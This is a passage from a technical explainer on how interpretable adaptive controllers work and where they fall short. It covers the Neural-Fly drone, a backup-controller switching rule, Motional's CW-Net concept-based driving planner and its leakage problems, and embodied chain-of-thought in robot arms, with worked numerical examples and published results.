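Here x is the drone's state (its velocity, its tilt and the commands to its four motors) and w is the wind. The neural network φ turns the state into four numbers. Neural-Fly multiplies these by a separate set of four coefficients for each of the three directions of force, so a is a list of 12 coefficients. The network stays fixed in flight, and only the coefficients change.

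O'Connell and colleagues trained the network on 12 minutes of drone flight data, with two minutes at each of six steady wind speeds, from zero to 6.1 metres per second. Training took five minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

A drone leans into the wind, so the network φ could have learned to recognise each training wind from the drone's tilt, a shortcut that might fail in a new wind. To discourage this, a second network was trained to identify the wind from φ's four outputs, and φ received a penalty when the second network was correct. The penalty moved information about the wind from φ into the coefficients.

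In flight, the drone works out the actual leftover force, y, from its acceleration. Neural-Fly then changes its estimated coefficients, â, at this rate:

rate of change of â = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s

The term −λâ slowly pulls the coefficients back towards zero. The term containing φâ − y adjusts them to reduce the difference between predicted and measured force. The last term responds to s, which combines the drone's errors in position and velocity, so the coefficients also change if the drone is off course. P sets the size of the corrections and changes during flight, while R is larger when the measurements are noisier. The controller subtracts the predicted force φâ from its command to the motors, so the motors push back against the wind.

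### One coefficient in a rising wind

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a drone moves only forwards and backwards and has one coefficient. At its current speed and tilt, φ is 2 and â is 0.5, so Neural-Fly predicts a force of 1 newton and the motors cancel it. A gust then raises the true force to 3 newtons and pushes the drone slightly forward, making s = 0.1.

With λ = 0.1 and both P and R fixed at 1, the coefficient changes at this rate:

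−0.1 × 0.5 − 2 × (1 − 3) + 2 × 0.1 = −0.05 + 4 + 0.2 = 4.15 per second

The controller runs 50 times a second, so after one step of 0.02 seconds the coefficient rises to 0.583 and the predicted force to about 1.17 newtons. If the wind holds steady, most of the gap closes within half a second, and the coefficient settles near 1.5.

If the drone tilts for a turn and φ rises from 2 to 2.4, the predicted force immediately rises from 3 to 3.6 newtons, even though the coefficient stays the same. A controller that estimated the force directly could update its estimate only after the measured force changed. The learned function predicts how the drone's own movement changes the force, so the coefficient only has to adjust for changes in the wind.

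### Tracking errors and the cost of a readable version

O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone in a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide in a wind tunnel. They compared Neural-Fly with a standard controller that corrects for wind by adding up past errors, and with two advanced methods, INDI and L1, that estimate the leftover force directly. They also tested Neural-Fly-Constant, which uses the same update rule without a neural network. The table gives the drone's average distance from its planned path in centimetres.

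| Wind (metres per second) | Standard | INDI | L1 | Neural-Fly-Constant | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 28.2 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 12.1 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly did best in every wind, including winds twice as strong as any in its training data. Its lead over INDI was smallest in the strongest wind, at 14 per cent. A version whose network was trained on data from a smaller drone of a different design also beat all the other methods, with an average error of 9.4 centimetres in the strongest wind. Outdoors, in a gentle breeze, Neural-Fly had an error of 7.5 centimetres using satellite positioning.

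Comparing Neural-Fly with Neural-Fly-Constant gives a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by making the controller readable. Neural-Fly-Constant has three coefficients, the estimated forces in newtons in each of three directions, which a person can read directly. Neural-Fly's error was between 22 and 43 per cent smaller. This difference probably overstates the accuracy lost to readability, because removing the network also removed all information about how the drone's movement affects the force. A readable formula for air resistance might recover some of the difference, although O'Connell and colleagues argue that such formulas take a great deal of expert work and are often inaccurate.

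### What a person can read from the coefficients

After training, O'Connell and colleagues plotted the sets of 12 coefficients on a two-dimensional map. Sets from similar winds formed clusters, with those from the strongest winds at the top right. An engineer could therefore use the coefficients to judge roughly how strong the controller estimates the wind to be. When the researchers trained φ without the penalty for revealing the wind, the clusters overlapped more. The penalty was meant to help the drone cope with new winds, but it also made the coefficients easier to interpret.

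Individual coefficients are harder to interpret. None of them represents "headwind" or "gust", and a value of 1.5 can be interpreted only with the output of φ that it multiplies. Nobody can tell from the network's weights why a certain tilt should increase the force.

The product φâ is easier to check, because it is a force in newtons and the drone can measure the actual force. If the predicted and measured forces keep differing, the learned functions no longer fit the conditions, and an engineer can see this without understanding the network. The check does not identify the cause, which might be ice on a rotor or a wind unlike any in training.

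The coefficients change up to 50 times a second, so nobody could approve each new set before the drone uses it. Regulators of other systems that keep changing face the same difficulty.

### What the stability proof needs

O'Connell and colleagues proved that the drone's position error shrinks quickly until it is no larger than

C₁|d| + C₂|ε| + C₃(λ|a| + |rate of change of a|)

with each quantity at its largest value during the flight. Here d is the part of the force that φ cannot represent with any coefficients, ε is the measurement noise, and a is the best set of coefficients for the current wind. The C terms are constants that depend on the drone and the controller's settings. The drone can therefore stray further if the network is inaccurate, the sensors are noisy or the wind changes quickly.

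The proof does not require anyone to understand the network. It assumes that the drone obeys the equation of motion, that the noise is bounded and that the planned path has no sudden jumps. The training method also limits how much φ's outputs can change when its inputs change slightly.

The result does not establish how large d will be in an unfamiliar wind, so it guarantees a small error only if the network still fits. It also assumes the motors deliver the force the controller commands. O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near the motors' limits needs more research. This is a serious gap for a drone in a storm, because the MH-96 failed when the tail surfaces could no longer keep up with its commands.

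### The unlabelled code in a walking robot

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method for four-legged robots, adapts in a way that is harder to interpret. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy and an adaptation module entirely in simulation, then put them on a real robot without further training. The robot walked over rocks, sand, stairs and slippery ground.

RMA's adaptation module uses the robot's recent movements to infer a short list of numbers that describes the robot's surroundings, and the walking policy receives this list as an input. If a foot slips, the list changes and the robot walks differently. RMA adapts by updating this list while the networks' weights stay fixed.

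The numbers in RMA's list are unlabelled. One might reflect friction, the weight of a load, or a mixture of the two. Neural-Fly's coefficients are also unlabelled, but they combine into a force that the drone can measure. RMA's list goes straight into another neural network, so there is no measured quantity to compare it with. To find out whether the list represents slippery ground, an engineer would have to change the floor and see how the numbers respond, then change the numbers and see how the robot walks.

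### When a backup controller should take over

One way to use an opaque adaptive controller more safely is to pair it with a *backup controller*, a simple, separately checked controller that takes over when the main one leaves safe limits. The backup needs a switching condition that is easy to check. For a drone flying towards a wall, the condition might be to switch when the distance to the wall falls to

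vt + v²/(2b)

where v is the drone's speed, t is the delay before braking starts, and b is how quickly the backup can slow the drone down. At 6 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the backup must take over 5.1 metres from the wall.

If a tailwind reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 6.6 metres to stop. A drone that switched at 5.1 metres would hit the wall at about 3 metres per second. Designers therefore have to choose the switching distance for the worst wind they expect, so in calm air the backup will interrupt flights that the main controller could have completed safely.

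Switching to the backup too early can also be dangerous. In one of O'Connell and colleagues' demonstrations, Neural-Fly flew the drone through a gate with about 10 centimetres to spare. The standard controller, a natural choice of backup, had an average error of 9.9 centimetres even in a light wind on a slower path. In the strongest wind, switching to it would have raised the average error from 8.7 to 21.6 centimetres. Backup braking can often bring a car to a halt, as it did with one test car, but a drone that stops in mid-air still has to hold its position against the wind.

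The X-15-3 had a manual version of this arrangement, because the pilot could disengage the MH-96 and still move the tail through the stick's mechanical link. An automatic switch could have disengaged it without Adams having to remember, for example when the tail surfaces had moved back and forth at full speed for more than a second. But the surfaces could also reach full speed during a large, deliberate roll, and losing the MH-96's damping during the descent would have been dangerous. NASA noted that a pilot who tried to damp an oscillation by hand during the descent could easily make it worse.

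A switching condition is short enough for people to check, even when the main controller is not. It also faithfully explains the change of control. If a display reads "backup on: tail at maximum speed", the pilot knows what actually triggered the switch and which controller is flying.

### Using explanations to choose the next adjustment

In *explanation-driven self-adaptation*, the system itself uses explanations to search for its next adjustment, whereas in the cases so far they were for people. A model predicts whether a combination of settings will meet the system's goals in the current conditions. Testing every combination may take too long, so the system first ranks the model's inputs by their influence on the prediction and concentrates on the most influential ones.

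Suppose a drone has six settings, such as speed and altitude, with ten possible values each. That makes a million combinations, and testing them all would take about 17 minutes at a thousandth of a second per prediction. If the ranking shows that speed and altitude matter most, the drone can keep the other four settings fixed and test 100 combinations in a tenth of a second.

In *Efficient Self-Adaptation using Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, Corsa (2024) developed a method of this kind and tested it on three cases, in robotics, autonomous flying and autonomous driving. Corsa reports that it significantly reduced the effort of planning adaptations. A later version, evaluated on six systems, adds plots of how the prediction changes as one setting varies.

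The saving depends on the ranking being right for the current conditions. A camera setting that rarely matters may become decisive in fog, and a drone that left it out of the search would miss the best adjustment. This is the weakness of simplified post-hoc explanations again, but here it would affect the drone's behaviour even if nobody read the explanation. *A Layered Control Loop Architecture for Transparent Self Adaptation* addresses it by narrowing the search with local rules that describe how the model behaves under particular operating conditions.

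Benecchi and colleagues (2026) use explanations to improve the predictive model. When conditions drift away from the training data, their system collects new examples near the drift and varies the inputs that matter most there. On a benchmark for teams of people and machines, this reduced errors in the system's adaptation decisions and helped it meet its dependability goals more often. The explanation-guided method brought larger gains than the other ways of adding data they tried, and its overhead was negligible compared with that of formally verifying the decisions.

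## A robotaxi planner made to decide through named concepts

The walking robot that used RMA adapted through a list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a robotaxi developer, tried to label the numbers inside a driving network. Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), makes an existing planner base its choice of path on concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". They claim that it gives faithful explanations with almost no loss of driving performance.

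Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026. Seven of the nine authors worked at Motional, including its chief executive, Laura Major. Motional also supplied the planner and the test car, so it had an interest in the result.

### From candidate paths to a choice

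The planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next. Other software first turns the data from cameras and laser sensors into a summary of the scene. Motional's planner then compares many candidate trajectories, each of which is a path with a speed at every moment. A neural network turns the scene and each candidate into a list of numbers, and its last layer reduces that list to a single score. In simplified notation, the planner chooses the trajectory τ with the highest value of

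r(h(x, τ))

where x is the scene, h is the main body of the network and r is the last scoring layer. A person can read the final scores but not the numbers that r calculates them from.

CW-Net replaces r with two new layers. The concept layer, c, turns the list of numbers into a probability for each named concept. A new scoring layer, r′, then calculates the score from those probabilities alone, so the planner chooses the trajectory with the highest value of

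r′(c(h(x, τ)))

During training, the main body of the network stays frozen. The concept layer learns from driving scenes labeled with concepts (130 million, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*). The new scoring layer learns to pick the same trajectories as the original planner. This training therefore teaches CW-Net to copy the original planner rather than to drive better.

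Suppose there are only two concepts, "making progress" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and r′ doubles the first and subtracts three times the second. If the car continues, the concepts have values of 0.9 and 0.8, and the score is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6. If it brakes, both values are 0.1, and the score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the car brakes. An engineer can replay the scene with "approaching stopped vehicle" set to 0.1 for the trajectory in which the car continues. That trajectory's score rises to 1.5, so the car continues.

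Kenny and colleagues call the explanation causal because information about the scene can reach the score only through the concept values, and changing those values can change the choice. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) contrasts this kind of explanation with those in ordinary language, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate.

The display still shows only the value of each concept, not how strongly r′ responds to it. If r′ barely responds to "close to cyclist", that concept could read 90 per cent while something else makes the car brake. To find out which concept mattered, an engineer has to change one value at a time, as in the example.

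Kenny and colleagues also built a version that leaves the original scoring layer in place and runs the concept layer beside it. The planner chooses exactly as before, so the car drives just as well. However, the display is a post-hoc explanation, because setting a concept to zero would have no effect on the car. MIT News writes that CW-Net doesn't alter the original model, but this is fully true only of the parallel version.

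### Good driving scores, poor concept scores

To test whether the causal version drove worse than the original planner, Kenny and colleagues used nuPlan, a benchmark from Motional that builds driving simulations from recorded city traffic. CW-Net's driving scores were within 1 per cent of the original planner's. Tomov also reports a difference of less than 1 per cent in his account of the *Nature* version.

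The concept layer was much less accurate at naming what was on the road. In the preprint, its accuracy was 54 per cent. When CW-Net reported a concept, that concept was present 23 per cent of the time (its precision), and it detected 77 per cent of the concepts that were present (its recall).

If these figures pool all concepts and scenes, a concept would be present in about 164 of every 1,000 judgements. CW-Net would detect 126 of them and miss 38, and would report a concept 422 times when it was absent. These false alarms account for most of the low accuracy, and a display that never reported anything would be 84 per cent accurate. If the figures are instead averages over separate concepts, the counts would differ, but a driver would still see many false alarms at that level of precision.

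The concept layer did worst on bicycles. Its F1 score for them, which combines precision and recall, was zero, meaning that it never correctly detected one. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the *Nature* version's supplementary results still show errors in recognising concepts.

### Parked cars, a cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with an experienced safety driver ready to take over. The car used an earlier experimental planner. Tomov describes its performance as competitive but acknowledges "notable gaps", which the researchers hoped the display would help explain.

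The test with parked cars used the parallel version, in which the original scoring layer still chose the path, so the concepts on the display did not cause anything the car did. They could still help the driver if certain concepts usually accompanied certain manoeuvres. But the test used a post-hoc explanation, so it can't support the claim that drivers benefited from a causal one.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov attributes the false detection to the planner's training data and says the explanation helped the researchers understand and eventually fix the fault.

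Removing the cone disproved the driver's explanation but did not by itself prove the display's. To prove that one, the researchers would need to lower the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" and check whether the car drove on. If that concept caused the stop, the display was faithful to the planner even though it was wrong about the road.

The driver's misunderstanding in the cyclist test was more dangerous. The car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist after noticing that the display always showed "close to cyclist" below 1 per cent. Later analysis found that the planner had been choosing trajectories that would have caused a collision, and that separate rule-based safety systems had stopped the car.

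Accounts differ on what the display revealed. MIT News says the explanations showed that emergency braking had stopped the car. According to Tomov and The Rundown, the display only gave the driver a reason for doubt, and investigators established the cause afterwards. The second account is more plausible, because CW-Net explains the planner, which did not include the backup braking. Like the switching conditions for backup controllers described earlier, a message such as "emergency braking on" would have shown the driver directly what had stopped the car.

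The low reading also had two possible causes. Either the planner had no information about the cyclist, or it had the information and the concept layer failed to recognise it. The second was a real possibility because the concept layer's F1 score for bicycles was zero. The Rundown reports that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but that the experimental planner was not configured to use cyclists as an input. The display had therefore exposed a permanent gap that would have affected every cyclist the car met. An engineer could have found it by checking the planner's list of inputs, but a driver who had watched the car stop safely every time had no reason to ask for that check.

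### What people learned from the display

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a robot decides, which they use to predict what it will do. The safety driver's mental model changed in the cone and cyclist tests, but a few tests on one track can't show how most people would respond. Kenny and colleagues therefore ran larger studies online.

The preprint reports a study that measured how strongly 120 participants agreed with the driver's initial mistaken beliefs. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

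The explanations clearly changed what people believed, but the study used situations where the obvious belief was wrong and the display pointed away from it. It doesn't show what happens when the driver is right and the display is wrong. With a precision of 23 per cent, false alarms would be common, and a persuasive display could make a correct mental model worse.

The studies in the *Nature* version came closer to measuring how well people predict the vehicle's behaviour. The Rundown describes two studies, one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed 99 participants who had passed attention checks. The second compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is fairer than comparing them with no information, since people may predict better just from having more to look at. Participants who received concept explanations made better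 predictions, including during surprising events.

The 99-person study used recordings from a car driven by a person on public roads around Las Vegas. It therefore gives good evidence that named concepts help people anticipate what a car will do in traffic, but less direct evidence that they help people catch a planner's mistakes. The cyclist test involved such a mistake, but it had only one driver.

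Neither the track tests nor the online studies measured whether drivers prevented more crashes. A safety driver has to notice the display, interpret it and act while watching the road. On their project page, as The Rundown summarises it, the researchers acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display must not distract them. The information may therefore be more useful to prepare a driver than to warn one. After the cyclist test, for example, the driver could slow down or take control sooner the next time a cyclist appeared.

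### What a matching score can hide

Tomov concludes that CW-Net provides explanations without sacrificing performance. That is a fair summary of the nuPlan results, but the original planner already had serious faults. A network trained to copy another will copy its mistakes, and the frozen layers make some of them impossible to correct. If the main body of the network receives no information about cyclists, no concept layer placed after it can recover that information. CW-Net and the original could then have identical scores and the same dangerous inability to account for cyclists.

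The new scoring layer also copied the original planner imperfectly, reproducing its rankings with 94 to 95 per cent accuracy. Many of the differences were probably harmless, because two candidate trajectories may be almost identical. But this average doesn't show whether the serious differences occurred mainly in rare situations.

Suppose that one scene in 100 is unusual, and that the original planner fails in 10 per cent of those scenes while the copy fails in 50 per cent. If they do equally well in all other scenes, the copy's overall success rate is only 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 percentage points lower. The copy would meet the "within 1 per cent" standard despite failing five times as often in unusual scenes. These numbers are invented, but any average over mostly ordinary driving can hide such a difference.

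NuPlan scores are also limited as evidence about adaptation. One nuPlan test compares a planner's trajectory with what the human driver did next, and another lets the planner drive in simulation. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that these two tasks conflict. The planner that best matched the human driver received only the centre line of its lane and ignored all other traffic, so a high score on that test does not show that a planner responds to other vehicles.

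Simulated driving has a weakness too, because the other cars may behave unrealistically. NuPlan's usual simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that ignores vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so they don't react when the tested car tries to change lanes. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) replaced them with ones trained on real traffic, and also tested planners in modified, more extreme scenes. In those scenes, every learned planner's performance dropped abruptly, while rule-based planners maintained reasonable basic behaviour.

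CW-Net was not part of that comparison, but it is a learned planner up to its final stage, so we should not expect it to be as stable as a planner made entirely of rules. In extreme scenes, the concept layer might make it worse than the original planner by removing a useful cue, or better by removing a misleading one. To measure the effect, researchers would have to run both planners through the same unfamiliar scenes and compare their failures.

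### Situations the list has no name for

Under CW-Net's formula, r′ must give two trajectories the same score if they produce the same concept values, even if the original network could distinguish between them. If no concept covers loose objects, a path over a fallen mattress could score the same as a clear one. A hospital robot with no concept for water has to misread a flooded corridor for the same reason.

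Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the incompleteness gap. CW-Net's small loss on nuPlan suggests that its concepts were sufficient for most of the benchmark, but it is little evidence of how well they cover objects that rarely appear there. The SCoBots that played Pong also decided through a list chosen by people, but Pong has only three moving objects, while a city street can contain an almost unlimited variety of objects.

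Once engineers know that a concept is missing, they can add it, but they need labelled scenes that show it and have to retrain the concept layer and the new scoring layer. If they later improve the main network, its internal numbers may change meaning, and the concept layer will then have to be retrained. The display makes updates after deployment easier to plan because it helps engineers find faults, but it also adds work to every change in the main network.

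### Information that the names don't cover

A network can also make up for missing concepts through *leakage*, which is harder to see. The concept values in CW-Net are probabilities, and small differences between them can carry information unrelated to the concepts' names.

Suppose a network must classify a handwritten digit as odd or even using only the probability that it is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5. A clearly written 7 might produce 0.01 and 0.03, while an 8 produces 0.02 and 0.01. The next layer can learn to tell them apart from these tiny differences, even though neither digit is a 4 or a 5. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a digit experiment of this kind and shows that even uninformative concepts can produce accurate answers.

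*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a precise definition. Let Cᵢ be the true label for a concept, Ĉᵢ the network's value for it, and Y the correct answer to the task. The concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In driving, Cᵢ might record whether there is a stopped vehicle ahead, and Y might be the best trajectory. If the network's value for "approaching stopped vehicle" predicts the trajectory better than the true answer would, it must contain something else, perhaps the curve of the road. A value can also leak information about a different concept, for example if "close to cyclist" rises slightly whenever there are parked cars.

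Training a network's concepts and main task together can encourage leakage, because the network performs better when its concept values carry any information useful for the task. Training the concept layer first doesn't solve the problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even in concept layers trained without any information about the later task.

CW-Net's results give reason to suspect leakage. Most of the concepts it reported in the preprint were false alarms, yet a scoring layer that received only the concept values could copy the original planner with an accuracy of about 95 per cent. The values may contain much of what the planner needs without meaning what their names suggest. Alternatively, some readings counted as errors may be sensible warnings that the planner can use, such as a reading of 60 per cent for "approaching stopped vehicle"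 when the road is clear.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm performance, so a good driving score can't rule it out. The paper measures leakage by training two simple classifiers to predict the correct answer, one from the true concept labels and the other from the network's concept values. If the second classifier does better, the values contain extra information. Motional could run a similar test by trying to predict the original planner's choices first from human labels alone and then from CW-Net's values.

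With leakage, CW-Net's explanations would still be causal, because the concept values would determine the choice, but the concept names would not fully describe what those values represent. If r′ inferred a bend in the road from the difference between 31 and 34 per cent for "close to cyclist", a driver would see a low cyclist reading both times and could not tell that the difference had affected the steering.

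Designers could prevent much of this by rounding every concept to yes or no before it reaches the scoring layer, but they would also lose useful detail. Two braking trajectories with values of 0.9 and 0.6 for "approaching stopped vehicle" would both become "yes", and the planner could no longer use that concept to prefer the gentler approach. With ten yes-or-no concepts, r′ could give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different scores. In this case, interpretability would reduce how finely the planner can distinguish between trajectories. The 1 per cent result doesn't measure this loss, because CW-Net used probabilities.

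### Correcting a concept in unfamiliar conditions

Named concepts also let a person correct a network while it is in use. A radiologist who sees that a network has missed a fracture can set "fracture" to yes, and the network recalculates its diagnosis. Such corrections could help a robot recover after misreading an unfamiliar scene, but only if the rest of the network responds to them properly.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this with image classifiers in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. Some classifiers represented each concept as a single value, while others used a list of numbers to leave room for information missing from the labels. On familiar images, the extra room closed the incompleteness gap and made the classifiers more accurate.

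The longer lists became a disadvantage when the researchers added noise to photographs of birds. Even after a person had corrected every concept, the network was significantly less accurate on the noisy images than on the clean ones. The corrections fixed the named information but left the unlabelled information, which the noise had corrupted. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning". Networks that used a single value for each concept were equally accurate on noisy and clean images once every concept was correct, because each correction replaced the whole value.

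CW-Net also shows one probability per concept, so correcting a probability removes any hidden information it contained but leaves any in the others. An engineer who corrected only "approaching stopped vehicle" in a recording made in fog could still get a poor trajectory, because fog had altered the hidden information in the remaining probabilities. Nobody would have time to correct them all in a moving car.

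Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM, which allows unlabelled information through only when the network is confident about a concept. It multiplies that information by

1 − H(p)

where p is the concept's probability and H is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. At a probability of 99 per cent, H is about 0.08 and the network keeps 92 per cent of the extra information. At 90 per cent it keeps about 53 per cent, and at 50 per cent it keeps none. In their tests on image tasks, MixCEM was more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with or without corrections.

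The method relies on a network becoming less certain in unfamiliar conditions, as the networks in these experiments usually did. It protects less well against confident mistakes. If a planner assigned a 99 per cent probability to there being a stopped vehicle when the track was empty, MixCEM would let through nearly all of the unlabelled information.

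## Robot arms that write out a plan before they move

Unlike CW-Net, which can report only the concepts on its list, a vision-language-action model can describe anything it has words for, including a fallen mattress that no engineer thought to list. Researchers have trained such models to write a description and a plan before each movement of a robot arm. The arms became better at unfamiliar tasks, but in later experiments much of the improvement remained when the models no longer wrote anything.

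### What the model writes

Language models often answer hard questions better if they write out intermediate steps, a practice called chain-of-thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted it for robots in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In their version, *embodied chain-of-thought* (ECoT), the steps also describe the robot's position and the objects around it.

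They started from OpenVLA, an openly available VLA that encodes each movement of the arm in seven tokens (the small units that a language model produces). With ECoT, the model produces about 350 tokens for each movement, nearly all of them text. For the instruction "put the lemon in the blue cup", an invented trace might read:

- **Task:** Put the lemon in the blue cup.
- **Plan:** Move to the lemon, grasp it, move to the cup, release it.
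- **Current step:** The lemon is still on the table, so move to the lemon.
- **Movement:** The lemon is to the left of the gripper and below it, so move left and down.
- **Gripper:** at pixel (142, 96).
- **Objects:** lemon, in a box from (88, 130) to (112, 152); blue cup, in a box from (170, 110) to (205, 160).

The model outputs the movement itself only after writing this text. It generates the text in order, so the positions in the last two lines can't have influenced the earlier words "move left and down", although both may come from the same features of the image. A reader could easily mistake those positions for the reason behind the movement.

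The training text was also written after the fact. People had steered the arm by remote control through 60,000 demonstrations without recording their reasons. Zawalski and colleagues used an object detector to add the boxes and took the movement phrases from the arm's recorded motion. Gemini, a Google language model, then wrote the plans and a short explanation for each step, so the arm's model learned to imitate Gemini's guesses about why a person had moved the arm. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the arm's model could state one plan and carry out another, though they found that its text and actions usually agreed. That agreement does not establish whether the text gives the real cause of an action, a question researchers have tested more directly on driving models.

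### A gain of 28 points

Zawalski and colleagues tested each model in 314 trials on a real arm. Many tasks involved unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar instructions or spatial relations such as "left" and "middle". From the usual camera position, OpenVLA succeeded in 44 per cent of trials and ECoT in 66 per cent. From an unfamiliar position, the rates were 30 and 64 per cent. ECoT's success rate was on average 28 percentage points higher, although both models had learned from the same demonstrations.

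In 2024 this put ECoT ahead of RT-2-X, a Google model with about eight times as many parameters. Newer models now outperform OpenVLA, so the result is useful mainly as a comparison of one model with and without the text.

A version that wrote only the plan and the current step succeeded in 48 per cent of trials from either camera position, so writing about positions and movements added another 16 to 18 points. The effect of the full text varied by task. When the robot was told to put the edible object in a bowl, success rose from 25 to 88 per cent with the usual camera, but when it was told to put a mushroom in a tall cup, success fell from 80 to 30 per cent.

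### Correcting the arm by editing its text

In one failed trial, a person asked for a screwdriver and the arm reached for a hammer. The model's text showed that it had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver, so an observer could tell that the model had misidentified the object rather than missed its grasp.

Zawalski and colleagues then tested whether people could use the text to correct the arm. They chose difficult tasks on which ECoT succeeded 32 per cent of the time without help. A person could interrupt each attempt once, for example to say where the screwdriver was. ChatGPT rewrote the model's text to agree with the person, and the arm continued with the corrected text for the next five steps. The success rate rose by 48 percentage points, to about 80 per cent.

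OpenVLA and RT-2-X also received one correction per attempt, which ChatGPT worked into their instructions, but they improved less than ECoT. An instruction has no obvious place for a detail such as "the gripper is above the cup, so release the mushroom now", whereas ECoT's text already has separate lines for the current step and the movement.

This is good evidence that readable text can help a robot recover. It also shows that editing the text changes what the arm does, at least when the edit is about the next step or the location of an object. But the correction worked only because a person watching noticed the mistake and knew the answer. An arm working alone would still have failed about two-thirds of these tasks.

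### Three explanations for the improvement

Producing 350 tokens instead of seven makes the arm slow. Zawalski and colleagues made the model 24 per cent faster by reusing the plan for five steps, with no loss of success in 25 trials. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ECoT, asked whether the model needed to write out a plan at all.

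They considered three explanations for its success:

- **Better features.** Learning to write about objects and movements teaches the network which parts of an image matter.
- **Easier learning.** The text breaks a hard problem into smaller ones. The network can first learn which action goes with "move left", and later learn when to move left.
- **More computation.** A longer output gives the network more processing before it acts, whatever the words say.

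To tell these explanations apart, they trained several versions of the same model. In *pre-training*, the network first learned only to write the text, then only to act. In *co-training*, it learned both at once from separate examples. Both methods test whether the text improves the network's features.

In *scaffolding*, the network received the text as an input during some of the training but was never trained to write it, to test whether the text makes learning easier. In *reasoning dropout*, the network learned to write the text and then act, but some training examples left the text out, so the finished model could work with or without it. A final version produced meaningless "thinking tokens" in place of the text, to test the effect of computation alone.

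The table gives success rates in per cent. The simulated tests used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 manipulation tasks, in its original form, with objects moved, and with objects moved and distracting ones added. Each version had 13,500 simulated trials. Chen and colleagues tested only the most promising versions on a real arm, with 111 trials each.

| Training method | Text while running | Simulation | Real arm |
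|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | none | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full ECoT | yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning dropout | none | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Pre-training | none | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Scaffolding | none | 70.3 | not tested |
| Co-training | none | 69.3 | not tested |
| Thinking tokens | meaningless | 63.4 to 63.9 | not tested |

The results for pre-training and dropout suggest that most of the benefit came from learning to write the text, which improved the features the network used for acting. Scaffolding helped slightly. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because the thinking tokens made the model worse. This model had about a billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

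### Where writing still helped

In simulation, reasoning dropout kept nearly all of ECoT's gain without generating text. On the real arm, it kept only about 10 points of ECoT's 27-point gain. Without the text, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When the target stood higher than in training, full ECoT succeeded in 58 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent for dropout and 8 per cent for the model trained only on actions.

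Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were similar enough for the network to memorise what a written plan would have contained. The real tasks varied more. If this explanation is right, writing out a plan is most useful in unfamiliar situations, where a safety-critical robot most needs help.

Pre-training complicates this account. It kept 19 points of full ECoT's 27-point gain on the real arm, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. It put a watermelon on a towel in 83 per cent of trials, against 67 per cent for full ECoT, while the model trained only on actions never succeeded. However, each group of real tasks had only about nine trials, so single results like this one are unreliable.

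Leaving out the text makes decisions much faster. Full ECoT made 1 to 1.2 decisions a second on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, with optimised software. The versions without text made three to four on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, which Chen and colleagues describe as a threefold gain. On the 4090, without the optimised software, full ECoT made only 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second, so leaving out the text made decisions six to 13 times faster on the same hardware. An arm that kept moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel at least 20 centimetres between decisions with the text on the 4090, and about three without it.

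### When more text made the model worse

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a study from Xiaomi Robotics, examined the same question with far more data, almost 979,000 recorded robot tasks totalling 2,592 hours. The researchers first trained a model on one kind of text at a time. They tested it on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes unfamiliar objects and indirect instructions.

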